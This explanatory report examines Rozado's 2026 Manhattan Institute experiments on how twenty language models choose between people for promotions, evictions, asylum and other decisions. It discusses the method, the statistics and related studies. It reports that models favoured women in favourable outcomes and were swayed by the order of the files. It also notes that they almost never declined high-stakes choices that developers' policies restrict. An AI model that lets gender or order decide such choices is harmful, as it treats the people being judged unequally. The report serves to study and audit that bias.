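# The Manhattan Institute's test of how fairly language models choose between people

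## Who made the report, and what did it ask?

On January 8, 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank in New York, published a set of experiments on how artificial intelligence chooses between people. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had twenty large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) choose between two people in 24 sorts of decision, such as which employee to promote, who gets a mortgage, and which tenant to evict. When being picked was good for the person, the models picked the woman in 56.4% of cases. When it was bad, the split was nearly even, with the man picked in 51.3% of cases. Ethnicity made almost no difference. The order of the two files mattered about as much as gender. When the outcome was good, the models picked whoever came first in 57.2% of the gender experiments' choices. The Manhattan Institute's press release,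 *New Report* (2026), fairly described the effects as "measurable, albeit modest".

### The author and the publisher

David Rozado is an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, where he teaches information technology. According to his University of Buckingham profile page, *Mr David Rozado*, he earned a doctorate in computer science from the Autonomous University of Madrid in 2011 and is an honorary fellow at Buckingham.

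Rozado is best known for measuring bias in AI systems. In March 2023 he published a paper in which ChatGPT's answers to political questions leaned moderately left and socially libertarian. *David Rozado* (2023), a post on a blog about chatbots, records an objection from other AI researchers that political tests of this kind overlook the negative stereotypes about marginalized groups that chatbots often produce. Rozado then turned to hiring, and wrote in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, that all 22 models in an earlier résumé study had favored women. He concluded that AI should not make high-stakes decisions on its own until people can be confident that it is fair.

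So he already had a result, and a view about what it meant, when he began the 2026 experiments. That is a reason to examine the design closely, but little reason to doubt the counts, since he put the prompts and every model's answers online, where anyone can recount them.

Rozado describes his research as broader than gender or race. When he won a New Zealand award for AI research, he told the Otago Daily Times (*Award-winner ‘humbled and grateful’*) that he studies "epistemic integrity", which roughly means whether a system applies the same standards every time it weighs information. He gave the example of a medical AI that researchers had trained to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays. It learned to recognize which hospital an image came from, using scanner marks in the corners, and then relied on how common pneumonia was at that hospital. It could therefore get the right answer for a reason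 that had little to do with the patient's lungs. Rozado suspects that language models take similar shortcuts, and he named the order of items in a prompt as one arbitrary factor that changes their output. He also said that newer models, including GPT-5, did better on his measures than the original ChatGPT.

The Manhattan Institute, which published the report, is an influential conservative think tank, according to Higher Ed Dive, a trade news outlet for universities. Founded in 1978, the institute says it aims to advance "opportunity, individual liberty, and the rule of law" and offers "constructive alternatives to identity politics". Discrimination policy is one of its main subjects. *Abolish DEI Bureaucracies and Restore Colorblind Equality in Public Universities* (Rufo, Shapiro and Beienburg, 2023) proposed that state legislatures close university offices for diversity, equity and inclusion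 (DEI), end mandatory diversity training and end preferences based on identity. In 2025, state lawmakers introduced 25 anti-DEI bills that drew on model legislation from the institute and another think tank, and five became law, according to a count by the free-expression group PEN America cited by Higher Ed Dive.

Eight months before Rozado's report, the institute published its fullest statement on discrimination law, VerBruggen's *Fight Bias and Legalize Meritocracy* (2025). VerBruggen argues for colorblind rules, under which governments and businesses may not treat people differently by race, whichever race would gain. He wants Congress to limit or abolish the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice, such as a written test for job applicants, can break the law if one group passes less often and the employer cannot show that the job requires the test. He also accepts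 that discrimination against Black Americans persists, and as part of a compromise he proposes that the government fund experiments to catch employers and landlords who practice it.

The finding that AI favors women fits the Manhattan Institute's concern about preferences for groups the law has historically protected. The rest of Rozado's report fits less well. He found almost no bias by ethnicity, the subject on which the institute has campaigned hardest. He also recommends that organizations track outcomes by group and look for disparate impact as well as unequal treatment of individuals, which is more than a strictly colorblind policy would require.

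### What a language model does with a name

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns one piece of text into another. The weights start out random. Developers adjust them by having the model predict the next word, or part of a word, across an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet. The model can then continue a sentence but has not learned to follow instructions. Developers teach it to do that in a second round of training, on examples of good answers. Many add a third round, in which the model learns which of several answers people prefer.

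A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. In one prompt, Rozado tells the model that it is an editor at a leading newspaper. He then gives it two op-eds, each under a short header with the author's name and gender, and asks it to name the author whose piece is more suitable for publication. The prompt doesn't instruct the model to consider or disregard gender.

Even when the task is to judge the op-eds, the header can affect a model's answer. A human editor can decide to skip the byline, but the model has no separate stage at which it sets the byline aside. It converts the whole prompt into numbers, and any part of the prompt can affect the result. In training it has also picked up which words tend to appear together. Rozado describes this as a kind of geometry in which the model stores related ideas near one another, so a first name may carry associations that the training text tended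 to make with women or with men. This makes an effect possible, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a name changes the model's decisions, and in which direction.

Social scientists have run that experiment on people for decades. In an audit study, researchers send out applications that match in everything except race or sex and count the replies. In written applications, the names have to signal race or sex. The economist Patrick Kline and two coauthors ran the largest such test that VerBruggen discusses, sending 83,000 fake applications to jobs at 108 big employers. About 25% of the white applicants heard back within 30 days, against 23% of the Black applicants. Rozado's method is similar, but it tests a language model instead of an employer.

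The test also shares a weakness with earlier audits. Names suggest social class as well as race, as VerBruggen points out, and different "black" names suggest different classes, so an audit's result can depend on which names the researchers chose. Rozado drew on lists of the 200 most common names for each group and in most runs stated the gender or ethnicity outright. Stating it makes clear which group the model is reacting to, but makes the test somewhat less realistic, since few American job applicants state their sex at the top of an application.

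### The question

Rozado opens with an ethical question: "How should AI systems behave when asked to choose between people?" His experiments test whether a model treats two people alike when only their gender or ethnicity changes. This question is narrower and, unlike the ethical one, an experiment can answer it. He showed each model the same two files twice and swapped the labels the second time, so that men and women had equally good files over the whole run. A model whose choices didn't depend on gender should then choose women about half the time.

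His more ambitious aim was to learn which idea of fairness prevails in today's AI systems. One candidate is individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly whatever group they belong to. The other is group fairness, which means having even outcomes across groups and may require treating individuals differently. The experiments probably can't distinguish the two. Because the men's and women's files are equally good, a model's result will be near 50% whether it ignores gender or balances the numbers of men and women. A result of 56% shows that the labels affected some choices, but not whether anybody designed the model with a theory of fairness in mind, let alone which one.

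### How much of this AI already does

Rozado writes that AI systems "may be increasingly entrusted with" life-changing decisions. For organ transplants and asylum claims, two of his scenarios, that is a guess about the future. Employers have already begun to entrust AI with such decisions, though it is hard to establish how widely.

Six in ten of the 1,342 US managers surveyed by Resume Builder said they use AI tools for decisions about the people who report to them, according to NewsNation's *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs*. Most of those users had used AI for decisions about raises, promotions or dismissals, and two-thirds had received no training in managing people with it. ChatGPT was the main tool for 53% of them, Microsoft's Copilot for nearly 30% and Google's Gemini for 16%. These are general-purpose language models of the sort Rozado tested.

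However, Resume Builder sells help with writing résumés, and alarming surveys about the job market bring it publicity. The bigger problem is that the survey does not separate different uses of chatbots. As NewsNation remarks, organizing the numbers for a performance review is very different from asking ChatGPT whether to fire someone. The survey supports the claim that managers consult chatbots about their staff, but not that chatbots make the decisions.

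Better evidence came out in 2026, but about a different technology. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by a team from Stanford and other universities into the algorithms of Pymetrics, whose software scores job applicants. The study covered more than 4 million applications to 156 employers, according to a summary under the same title on the news site AllMind. About 26% of the applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results were uneven enough to trigger federal scrutiny for discrimination. Because employers reuse the scores, one poor result could shut an applicant out of several jobs for up to 330 days.

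These records of real applications are far stronger evidence than a vendor's poll that employers let software sort people at scale. But Pymetrics builds specialized scoring tools, which don't read two files and pick a winner as a chatbot would, so the disparities are little evidence of how a language model would behave in the same role. Lawyers already treat automated screening as normal. Business Law Today's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* assumes that most large employers now use AI of some kind to screen applicants. It is not known how many of them let a general-purpose language model choose between candidates without anyone checking.

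### What the developers allow

On paper, at least the customers of the big American developers should not be letting models make high-stakes decisions without human review. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions without such review in areas that include employment, housing, credit, education, medicine and migration. The November 2025 version, which applied when Rozado's report came out, had a similar ban on high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person, which matters now that models can carry out tasks as well as give advice.

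Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare, unless a human supervises them. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the Grok models, forbids high-stakes automated decisions about people.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes into the most detail, and most of Rozado's scenarios have a counterpart in it. Anthropic bars customers from using its models to make or suggest arrest or sentencing decisions. For promotions, dismissals, rental applications, evictions, mortgages, university admissions, medical triage and asylum cases, a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it. The customer must also tell the person concerned that AI played a part. Neither list includes choosing an op-ed for a newspaper,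 another of Rozado's tasks.

Anthropic waives the review for a few decisions that are wholly favorable to the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. Rozado's favorable scenarios would not qualify, and they shouldn't, because promoting one employee, for example, means passing over a colleague who was up for the same post.

The tracking site ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's current policy to November 12, 2026. Anthropic appears to have once barred automated employment and housing decisions outright. Its 2025 *Usage policy update* then limited the human-review requirement to output that reaches consumers, which excluded dealings between businesses. On a plain reading, a company that asked Claude in January 2026 which of two employees to lay off, and kept the answer in-house, may not have needed a human reviewer.

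All of these are terms of service, which a developer can enforce only to the extent that it can see what its customers are doing. Rozado's twenty models included versions of Llama and DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they are used.

A customer who follows the rules may still miss the kind of skew Rozado measured. The customer's reviewer sees one recommendation at a time, often with a long, sensible-sounding justification. If the model picked the woman, she may well have had the better file. To learn whether her name made the difference, the reviewer would have to run the same two files again with the names swapped, then do the same for a great many other pairs.

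## How did the report test twenty language models?

Rozado ran, on a large scale, a test that a lone reviewer can't run for each recommendation. He needed situations that require a choice, files to read, names to put on the files, and a way to record tens of thousands of answers.

### The scenarios

In twelve of the 24 scenarios the outcome is good for the person the model picks, and in the other twelve it is bad. Grouped by area of life, they are:

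| Area | Good for the person picked | Bad for the person picked |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Promotion; seat on a board | Layoff; relocation; blame for a failed project; cut to the department's budget |
| Housing and money | Rental; mortgage; venture investment | Eviction |
| Immigration | Asylum | Deportation |
| Politics and media | Publication of an op-ed; a vote in an election | Defeat in a debate; removal of a social media post |
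| Family and education | Custody of a child; university place | Fault in a couple's dispute; blame for a conflict at school |
| Medicine | Organ transplant; priority in triage | None |
| Crime | None | Arrest; harsher sentence |

Some of the scenarios are opposites, such as asylum and deportation, but the favorable and unfavorable halves don't cover the same subjects. Both medical decisions are in the favorable half, and both criminal ones are in the unfavorable half. The models leaned toward women only in the favorable half, and the difference in subjects could explain some of that. A few scenarios are also hard to classify as favorable or unfavorable. For example, an employee might be glad to relocate.

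### The files

AI models wrote 50 documents for each scenario, or 1,200 in all, including op-eds, application letters, medical reports, police reports and managers' evaluations. To keep the documents from sounding alike, Rozado set five variations for each scenario. The op-eds, for example, were about the future of AI, technology in education, climate change, social media or mental health. He also varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

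Ten models wrote the op-eds: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Rozado picked them as the top performers among the twenty he was going to test. If each model wrote one op-ed on each of the five topics, that would account for all 50, though he doesn't say he divided the work that way.

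Half of the models tested therefore sometimes judged their own writing. A model might well favor text in its own style, but that can't produce a preference for women, because every file compared appeared once under a woman's name and once under a man's.

The files also had to make sense under either label. A police report that called the suspect "he" would contradict a header that listed the suspect as "female". In the earlier résumé study, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) told the models that wrote the résumés to leave out names and any clue to gender. He posted the documents for the new test, and the prompts used to write them, on the research repository Zenodo.

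### The names

For the gender experiments, Rozado drew first names at random from lists of 200 men's names and 200 women's names. Surnames for both sexes came from the same list of 200, so a surname could not hint at gender. Each document had two lines above it, one with the full name and one with "male" or "female".

The ethnicity experiments worked the same way, except that the second line gave the person's ethnicity as Black, white, Asian or Hispanic, and each group had its own lists of first and last names. Rozado credits these lists to research by Kosuke Imai, Santiago Olivella and Evan Rosenman, who built dictionaries of American names from voter records. The records come from six Southern states that ask people for their race when they register to vote, and more than 90% of the voters answered (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023, *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*).

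Their dictionaries contain two probabilities for every name. One is how common the name is within a group, and the other is how likely a person with that name is to belong to the group. Both are high for some names, such as Garcia. It is a very common Hispanic surname, and 91% of people named Garcia gave their origin as Hispanic in the 2020 census, according to the Census Bureau (2026). But Johnson and Williams are among the most common surnames for both Black and white Americans, so they are weak evidence of which group a person belongs to.

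Rozado describes his names as the most common in each group, which suggests that he used the first probability. If so, many of his Black and white candidates had names that either group might have, and the model learned their ethnicity mainly from the line that stated it. Finding no difference in the runs where he removed that line could therefore mean either that ethnicity had no effect on the choices or that the names often failed to convey it.

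The Southern voter records also skew the lists a little. Rosenman and colleagues found that the surnames Nguyen and Patel are more common among Asian voters in their data than among Asian Americans nationally, because a larger share of the South's Asian residents have Vietnamese or Indian roots. Their figures for most surnames closely match the census, but they had no census list of first names to compare with.

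Rozado doesn't say that he held sex constant in the ethnicity experiments. If one group's list had more women's names than another's, a preference for women could look like a preference for that group. The error would probably be small. If 60% of one group's first names were women's, against 50% of another's, a preference for women as strong as the one he measured from names alone would gain the first group about 0.4 percentage points. That is negligible beside the gender result, but the ethnic differences he found were also very small.

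### From prompt to recorded choice

The prompt for each decision had two parts, one setting the model's role and one giving the two numbered files and the task. In the op-ed scenario, the task was to "return the author's name", so the model had to use the cue under test to answer. An instruction to return "1" or "2" would have avoided this.

Every prompt started a new conversation. Otherwise, a model that had just chosen three women might have picked a man for balance, or seeing a pair a second time might have revealed the experiment. Rozado left the temperature at each provider's default for the choices. At most settings, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and he collected one answer per prompt.

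Models often answered at length and gave reasons, so Rozado had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each answer and extract the chosen name. An answer was invalid if the tested model refused to choose or if the extracted name did not exactly match one of the two candidates.

The number of decisions in the favorable gender experiment follows from the design:

20 models × 12 scenarios × 50 pairs × 2 showings = 24,000 decisions

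Of these, 23,983 were valid. Rozado puts the loss at about 0.01%, but the 17 missing decisions are 0.07% of the total. The mistake does not affect the results. In the unfavorable gender experiment, 23,991 decisions were valid and nine were missing. He gives no total for the ethnicity experiments, but the test statistics he reports for the favorable one are also consistent with about 24,000 decisions. Four ethnic groups make six possible pairings, so if he divided the decisions evenly, each pairing got about 4,000.

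The models refused to choose at most 26 times in the 48,000 decisions of those two gender experiments. They almost always answered even though the scenarios included arrests, deportations and the allocation of a single available organ, and developers restrict many such uses in their terms of service.

### One pair, shown twice

Suppose that the first file is an op-ed about climate change and the second is an op-ed about social media. In the first showing, Mary is the author of the climate piece and James is the author of the other. In the second showing the op-eds stay where they are and the names change places. A model can respond to the two showings in four ways:

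| First showing | Second showing | What the model picked twice | Women picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate (Mary) | Climate (James) | The first file | 1 of 2 |
| Social media (James) | Social media (Mary) | The second file | 1 of 2 |
| Climate (Mary) | Social media (Mary) | The woman | 2 of 2 |
| Social media (James) | Climate (James) | The man | 0 of 2 |

A model that judges only the writing will pick the same op-ed both times. That op-ed has a woman's name on it once and a man's name once, so the model picks one woman and one man. The same is true of every pair, so over the whole run the model picks women exactly 50% of the time, even if one op-ed in a pair is far better than the other.

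Real models are less consistent than that, but randomness alone doesn't favor either sex. If a model picks the climate piece 70% of the time, whoever wrote it, Mary wins 70% of the time in the first showing and 30% in the second, which averages to 50%. A real run would land near 50%, not exactly on it. Each model made 1,200 decisions in the favorable gender experiment. If a model had made them all by coin flip, the share of women it chose would fall within about three points of 50% in 19 runs out of 20. For a single model in a single scenario, with only 100 decisions, the margin is about ten points, too wide to detect an effect of the size Rozado found.

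The four outcomes also show what his headline figure means. Pairs in which the model stuck with one file add equally to both sexes, so only the other pairs can move the total:

Share of women = 50% + ½ × (% of pairs where the woman won twice − % where the man won twice)

The women's share of 56.4% therefore means that, out of every hundred pairs, the woman won twice in about 13 more than the man did. Very different models could produce this number. A model that chooses mostly on content might stick with the better file in 87 pairs out of a hundred and pick the woman twice in the other 13. A model that hardly takes content into account might pick the woman twice in 56 pairs and the man twice in 44. Rozado doesn't report how often each of the four outcomes occurred, although anyone could count them from his records of the individual decisions.

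### What the swap rules out

Because the label swap gave men and women the same files, better files for one group can't explain a finding of bias. That explanation is hard to rule out in real records. If a bank approves more loans for men, for example, the men may have had higher incomes. The swap also puts the woman first in one showing and second in the other, so a tendency to pick the first file doesn't favor either sex, though it can still distort individual decisions.

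Rozado concludes that any remaining difference must be due "solely to gender or ethnicity". That is right as long as "gender" means everything that changes with the label. Random draws from a long list average out the quirks of individual names, but not a difference between the two lists. If the women's names on average sounded younger or more middle-class than the men's, any resulting difference would count as an effect of gender.

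In the résumé study, Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" to test whether the method would find a bias where none should exist. At first the man was always A and the woman always B, and the models picked A in 52.3% of cases. They preferred the letter A, but in the totals by sex this would have looked like a slight preference for men. When he alternated which sex got which letter, all 22 models chose men and women equally often. This is good evidence that the method gives a result of 50% when the model can't tell men from women. The check also shows that an arbitrary label can easily shift choices by a couple of percentage points. Rozado describes no such check with the new documents, but the procedure is similar enough that the earlier result should still apply.

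### What it leaves open

The main weakness of the design is that the size of the effect depends on how similar the two files are. A name will rarely change the outcome when one applicant is plainly better, but it can easily do so when the two are nearly equal. Suppose that a woman's name multiplies a candidate's odds by the same factor in every pair, and that between two equal files the woman wins 56.4% of the time. In pairs where one file would otherwise win 95% of the time, women would then win only 51.2% of the time overall.

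So the 56.4% figure describes how these models handled these files, and other files could produce a different figure. In the résumé study, Rozado acknowledges that his files were closely matched and that the results may not hold for a more varied pool of applicants. He adds that employers often end up with a few finalists of similar quality, and that his test resembles this last stage of hiring. That defense is fair for promotions and university places, but weaker for mortgages or asylum claims, where each case usually has to meet a standard instead of beating one rival.

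The same problem complicates the comparison between good and bad outcomes. Two police reports may differ more than two application letters, because one suspect may have more evidence against them. The models would then choose men and women about equally often in the unfavorable scenarios, even if the labels affected their choices as strongly as in other scenarios. Rozado also found that the order of the files mattered much less in the unfavorable scenarios, as one would expect if those files were easier to tell apart. This is only a possibility, but the swap can't rule it out because it balances the files between men and women, not between scenarios.

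The models also had to choose, because the op-ed prompt offers no way to declare a tie or ask for more information, as a careful editor might. Rozado prefers side-by-side choices because he thinks they reveal biases that stay hidden when a model judges one person at a time. He is probably right, and this makes the test sensitive. But a forced choice can also turn a trivial leaning into a decision, so the results don't measure how much better the models rate women.

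In the main runs, the name and the explicit label always changed together, so those runs can't separate their effects. Rozado repeated the favorable scenarios without the label, and the difference between the two versions gives a rough idea of how much the label added. He reports no runs with the label but no name.

It is also unclear how he formed the pairs. Fifty documents can make 1,225 pairs, and he used 50 pairs for each scenario. He sampled pairs at random in the résumé study and probably did the same here, but he doesn't say so in his description of the new experiments. He also doesn't say whether all twenty models saw the same 50 pairs. If they did, the 2,000 decisions in each scenario were all about those 50 pairs. The result would still be precise for those documents, but it would be a less certain guide to how the models would treat others.

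Rozado names the artificial documents as one of the main limitations. Real ones have odd formatting, informal remarks and hints that a model might pick up. In university applications, for example, men and women may describe their achievements differently. The swap deliberately removes any such difference. That isolates the effect of the label, but the test can't detect a model that marks women down for modest wording, or men for boastful wording. In the résumé study, he argues that AI-written résumés probably resemble real ones because the models learned from enormous amounts of internet text. This is plausible for a résumé's general style, but it doesn't cover differences between men's and women's writing, which he had told the models to leave out.

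Rozado also lists smaller limitations, including that he tested only two genders and that the model that extracted the names may sometimes have made mistakes. He checked some of its work by hand and was confident that the vast majority was right. Random mistakes would mostly pull the results toward 50%, so they are unlikely to have created the preference for women.

The models are also getting old. Those that wrote the documents have version names dated from August 2024 to May 2025, and developers have released many newer models since. But the method doesn't depend on any particular model, and the files and prompts are online, so other researchers could give the same pairs to current models.

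## Did gender or ethnicity change the choices?

Gender changed some of the choices, mostly when the outcome was good for the person picked. Ethnicity had a weaker effect, and only when the prompt stated it explicitly. Models that gave women more than half of the promotions and mortgages gave men only slightly more than half of the layoffs and evictions.

Rozado reports three gender experiments:

| Experiment | Share of women picked | Women picked for every 100 men | Pairs in a hundred: woman picked twice, minus man picked twice |
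|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes, name and gender stated | 56.4% | 129 | +12.8 |
| Good outcomes, name only | 54.1% | 118 | +8.2 |
| Bad outcomes, name and gender stated | 48.7% | 95 | −2.6 |

The last column is a calculation from his percentages, which the label swap makes possible.

### Good outcomes

Of the 23,983 valid decisions about good outcomes, women won about 13,500 and men about 10,500. Since every file appeared once under a woman's name and once under a man's, these figures also describe the files. On average, a file won 56.4% of the time when it belonged to a woman and 43.6% of the time when it belonged to a man. For someone up for a promotion, that is a difference of 13 points in the chance of getting it, and nothing in the file accounts for it. (The rival's name changed too, so the 13 points are the effect of both changes together.)

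Most of the 20 models picked women significantly more often than men, even when Rozado tested each model separately. Twenty tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive even if no model had a preference, so he applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold to keep false positives to about 5% of the positive results. With 1,200 decisions per model, a model had to pick women roughly 53% of the time for the result to count as significant. A model below that threshold could still have had a slight preference.

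Women did significantly better in ten of the twelve favorable scenarios. These included child custody, where a stereotype favors mothers, but also venture investment and board seats, which have long gone mostly to men. A model that only reproduced past outcomes would have favored men in those last two.

The exceptions were the two medical scenarios, organ transplants and triage. Each scenario had about 2,000 decisions, enough to detect a deviation from 50% of just over two percentage points, so the medical results must have been close to even. If so, the models chose women about 57.7% of the time on average in the other ten scenarios.

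It is unclear why medicine was different. Medical files may simply leave less room for doubt. A triage note usually contains a pulse, a blood pressure and a list of symptoms, and often one patient is plainly sicker. Models might also ignore gender when lives are at stake, or when the decision depends on need instead of merit, but women did better in asylum cases, which also depend on need and often involve a life at stake.

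When Rozado removed the line stating the person's gender but left the name, the women's share fell from 56.4% to 54.1%. Their lead over an even split shrank by about a third, more than chance would explain. Rozado says the preference decreased "only slightly", whereas the Manhattan Institute announced that without such cues disparities are "greatly decreased or eliminated entirely". For gender, Rozado's wording is more accurate. Nearly every common first name indicates a person's sex, so the models still had most of the information.

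### How to read the statistics

Rozado reports a p-value below 10⁻⁸⁷ for the 56.4% result. A p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the labels made no difference. This p-value is so small mainly because he collected so many decisions. With 240 decisions instead of 24,000, an equally strong preference would have given a p-value of about 5%, on the border of what researchers usually count as significant.

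In the unfavorable scenarios, the models picked men 51.3% of the time. The p-value of about 1 in 20,000 is strong evidence that this preference isn't due to chance, but the effect is small, and Rozado rightly calls it "mostly inconsequential".

The p-value is also calculated as if every decision were a separate piece of evidence, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All of the decisions come from 20 models, several of them by the same developers, and from a fixed set of 50 documents per scenario. The preference appeared in most models and in ten kinds of decision, which is a better reason to believe in it.

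Rozado measures the size of the effect with Cohen's h, the distance between two percentages on a scale that gives extra weight to differences near 0% and 100%. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. He gets 0.26 by comparing the women's 56.4% with the men's 43.6%, which is the right comparison for finding out how much better a file did under a woman's name. But the two shares always add up to 100%, so the gap between them is twice the distance of either from 50%, where a neutral model would be. Measured from 50%, h is only 0.13, which is below the usual mark for a small effect.

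Neither number measures how often the name changed a model's answer. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which had models judge résumés one at a time, counted the pairs in which a model gave different answers for the man and the woman. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, favored the man in 1,750 such pairs and the woman in 827. Its overall gap was 1.9 points, which implies about 48,000 pairs in all. The model therefore gave the same answer for both sexes in roughly 95% of pairs and favored the man in about two-thirds of the rest.

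Even with such counts for Rozado's pairs, it would be hard to tell which individual choices the name had changed, because models also change their answers at random. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored CVs with different gender and origin labels. Changing the label altered the shortlist about as much as rerunning the same CVs did, and less than that for GPT-6.1 Sol. Rozado collected one answer per prompt, so a woman chosen both times a pair was shown may have been chosen by chance. Random changes favor neither sex over thousands of pairs, so the total can be trusted despite the randomness in single pairs.

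### Bad outcomes

For bad outcomes, the models picked the man in 51.3% of 23,991 decisions. Almost none of the 20 models showed a significant difference when analyzed separately. Only one of the twelve scenarios did, a dispute between two partners in which the models more often blamed the man.

That one scenario could account for the whole imbalance. If the other eleven were exactly even, an overall figure of 51.3% would require the models to blame the man in about 66% of relationship disputes. Rozado does not give the actual rate in the text. It may be lower, since several other scenarios could have tilted toward men by a point or two without reaching significance.

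When the outcome of being picked is bad, picking the man favors the woman. The models favored women in both halves of the experiment. Women came out 6.4 points better than parity when the outcome was good and 1.3 points better when it was bad.

### Ethnicity

The ethnicity experiments had the same design, with Black, white, Asian and Hispanic candidates. For good outcomes, most models showed no significant difference between groups. When Rozado pooled the results from all the models, he found that they selected white candidates slightly less often. He reports a chi-square of 87.01, a statistic that grows with both the differences between groups and the number of decisions. Cramér's V, which removes the influence of sample size and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.035. He calls this "extremely small".

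His text gives no percentages, but it is possible to work back to them. The calculation below assumes 24,000 decisions, as his description of the method implies, with each group appearing equally often. A neutral model would then give each group 25% of its picks, and V depends only on how far the four shares depart from that:

V² = (sum of the four squared departures from 25%) ÷ 0.75

A V of 0.035 corresponds to a typical departure of 1.5 percentage points from an equal share. If white candidates lost out and the other three groups shared the gain equally, white candidates would have received about 22.4% of all picks. Because they took part in only half of the decisions, they would have won about 45% of those, and their rivals 55%.

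In a direct contest, a white candidate would have been at nearly as much of a disadvantage against someone from another group as a man was against a woman. V makes the ethnic gap look smaller than the gender gap partly because it can't come near 1 in the ethnicity experiment. Each group is absent from half the decisions there, so even a model that always followed a strict ethnic ranking would score only 0.43. In the gender experiment, a model that always picked women would score 1, and the actual result works out at 0.13.

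The 45% figure is uncertain for two reasons. One is that V has more than one formula. The version for a table of candidates picked and not picked would put white candidates at about 47%, but it would take about 36,000 decisions to match the reported chi-square. The more serious reason is that Rozado doesn't say whether the four groups appeared equally often. If he drew them at random and showed the same pairs to every model, some groups would have had more chances to win than others, and this alone would typically produce a chi-square of about 40. Part of the apparent gap could then be due to the random draw. Anyone with his records could settle this by dividing each group's wins by its appearances.

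Most models showed no significant difference, but this is also weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems. A test of a single model, with 1,200 decisions, would miss a gap of this size more than half the time, though it would nearly always detect one as large as the gender preference.

Without the line that stated ethnicity, the four groups did about equally well. Names had accounted for most of the gender effect, but Rozado detected no ethnicity effect from names alone. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the models may often have been unable to infer ethnicity from a name.

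For bad outcomes, no model showed a significant ethnic difference. Rozado found the gap for good outcomes only by pooling the models, and he reports no pooled test for bad ones. The safer conclusion is that any ethnic difference in layoffs, arrests and deportations was too small to detect in one model at a time.

### Why did the models not pick men for layoffs?

Women were chosen for 48.7% of the bad outcomes, such as layoffs, which is between the shares expected from two possible kinds of bias. If a model had only tended to name the woman when it was unsure, women's share would have been about 56% for both layoffs and promotions. If it had favored women's interests to the same degree throughout, their share of the bad outcomes would have been about 44%.

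A mixture of two tendencies could roughly produce the observed results. One would be a 3.9-point tendency to choose whatever is good for women, and the other a 2.6-point tendency to name women whether the outcome is good or bad. The two would add up when the outcome was good and mostly cancel when it was bad. There is no direct evidence that models have both tendencies. A researcher could check by having models choose people for something neither good nor bad, such as who speaks second at a meeting.

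#### Rewards and penalties

On average, the models favored women when they gave something out and treated the sexes alike when they imposed a penalty. Evidence from other experiments suggests that this pattern is too simple to be a general rule.

The gender a model favors can depend on whether the reward is a job or a salary. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged identical résumés under men's and women's names. They rated the women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them. Some models offered women about 89 cents for every dollar they offered men.

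Penalties can also depend on gender. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 short accounts in which a narrator admits to bad behavior and asks for advice. In one, the narrator has spent money meant for feeding bees through the winter and told a partner to trust the plan. Each account had a male and a female version. The researchers gave both versions to ten models, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, also rated how harsh all the replies were. In conflicts between partners, the replies put the full blame on the narrator 23 percentage points more often when the narrator was a man. With GPT-5.4, for example, the rate was 90% for men and 68% for women.

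This fits Rozado's one significant result for bad outcomes, the relationship disputes. However, the accounts about couples changed the partner's sex along with the narrator's, so the models may have been protecting a girlfriend as much as condemning a man. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) notes that results in studies of human moral judgment also depend on whose gender the researchers change. In the accounts of public conflicts, where Si and colleagues changed only the narrator's sex, the difference in full blame fell to 6 points. A rule that gender matters only for rewards can't explain that remaining difference.

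How strong a model's preference looks can also depend on which way round the question is put. *BiasLab* (2026) presented ten models with the claim that men make better managers and with the claim that women do. The models firmly rejected the first claim but only weakly supported the second, and one model, Llama 4 Maverick, rejected both. The paper calls this pattern "protective rather than assertive". If it carried over to decisions about people, one might expect models to favour women most strongly when protecting them from bad outcomes, but Rozado found the opposite.

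#### Clearer files

The difference may instead come from the files. If the unfavorable files produced fewer close calls, a label would have had fewer chances to change the choice. For example, one tenant may have missed a single rent payment while the other started a kitchen fire.

The files in the unfavorable pairs would have to be very unevenly matched to bring the imbalance down to 51.3%. If the favorable pairs were all exact ties and gender had an equally strong effect in both halves of the experiment, one file in each unfavorable pair would have to be strong enough to be picked about 95% of the time without labels. If the favorable pairs were also uneven, with one file picked 80% of the time, that figure would rise to about 97%. Such uneven pairs seem unlikely in twelve sets of AI-written documents, though they are possible for police reports and incident logs.

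*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that it matters how closely matched the candidates are. The researchers built résumés from real job advertisements and made some candidates better or worse by adding or removing one, two or three qualifications. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different signs of race and gender. The nine models could pick a candidate or decline to choose.

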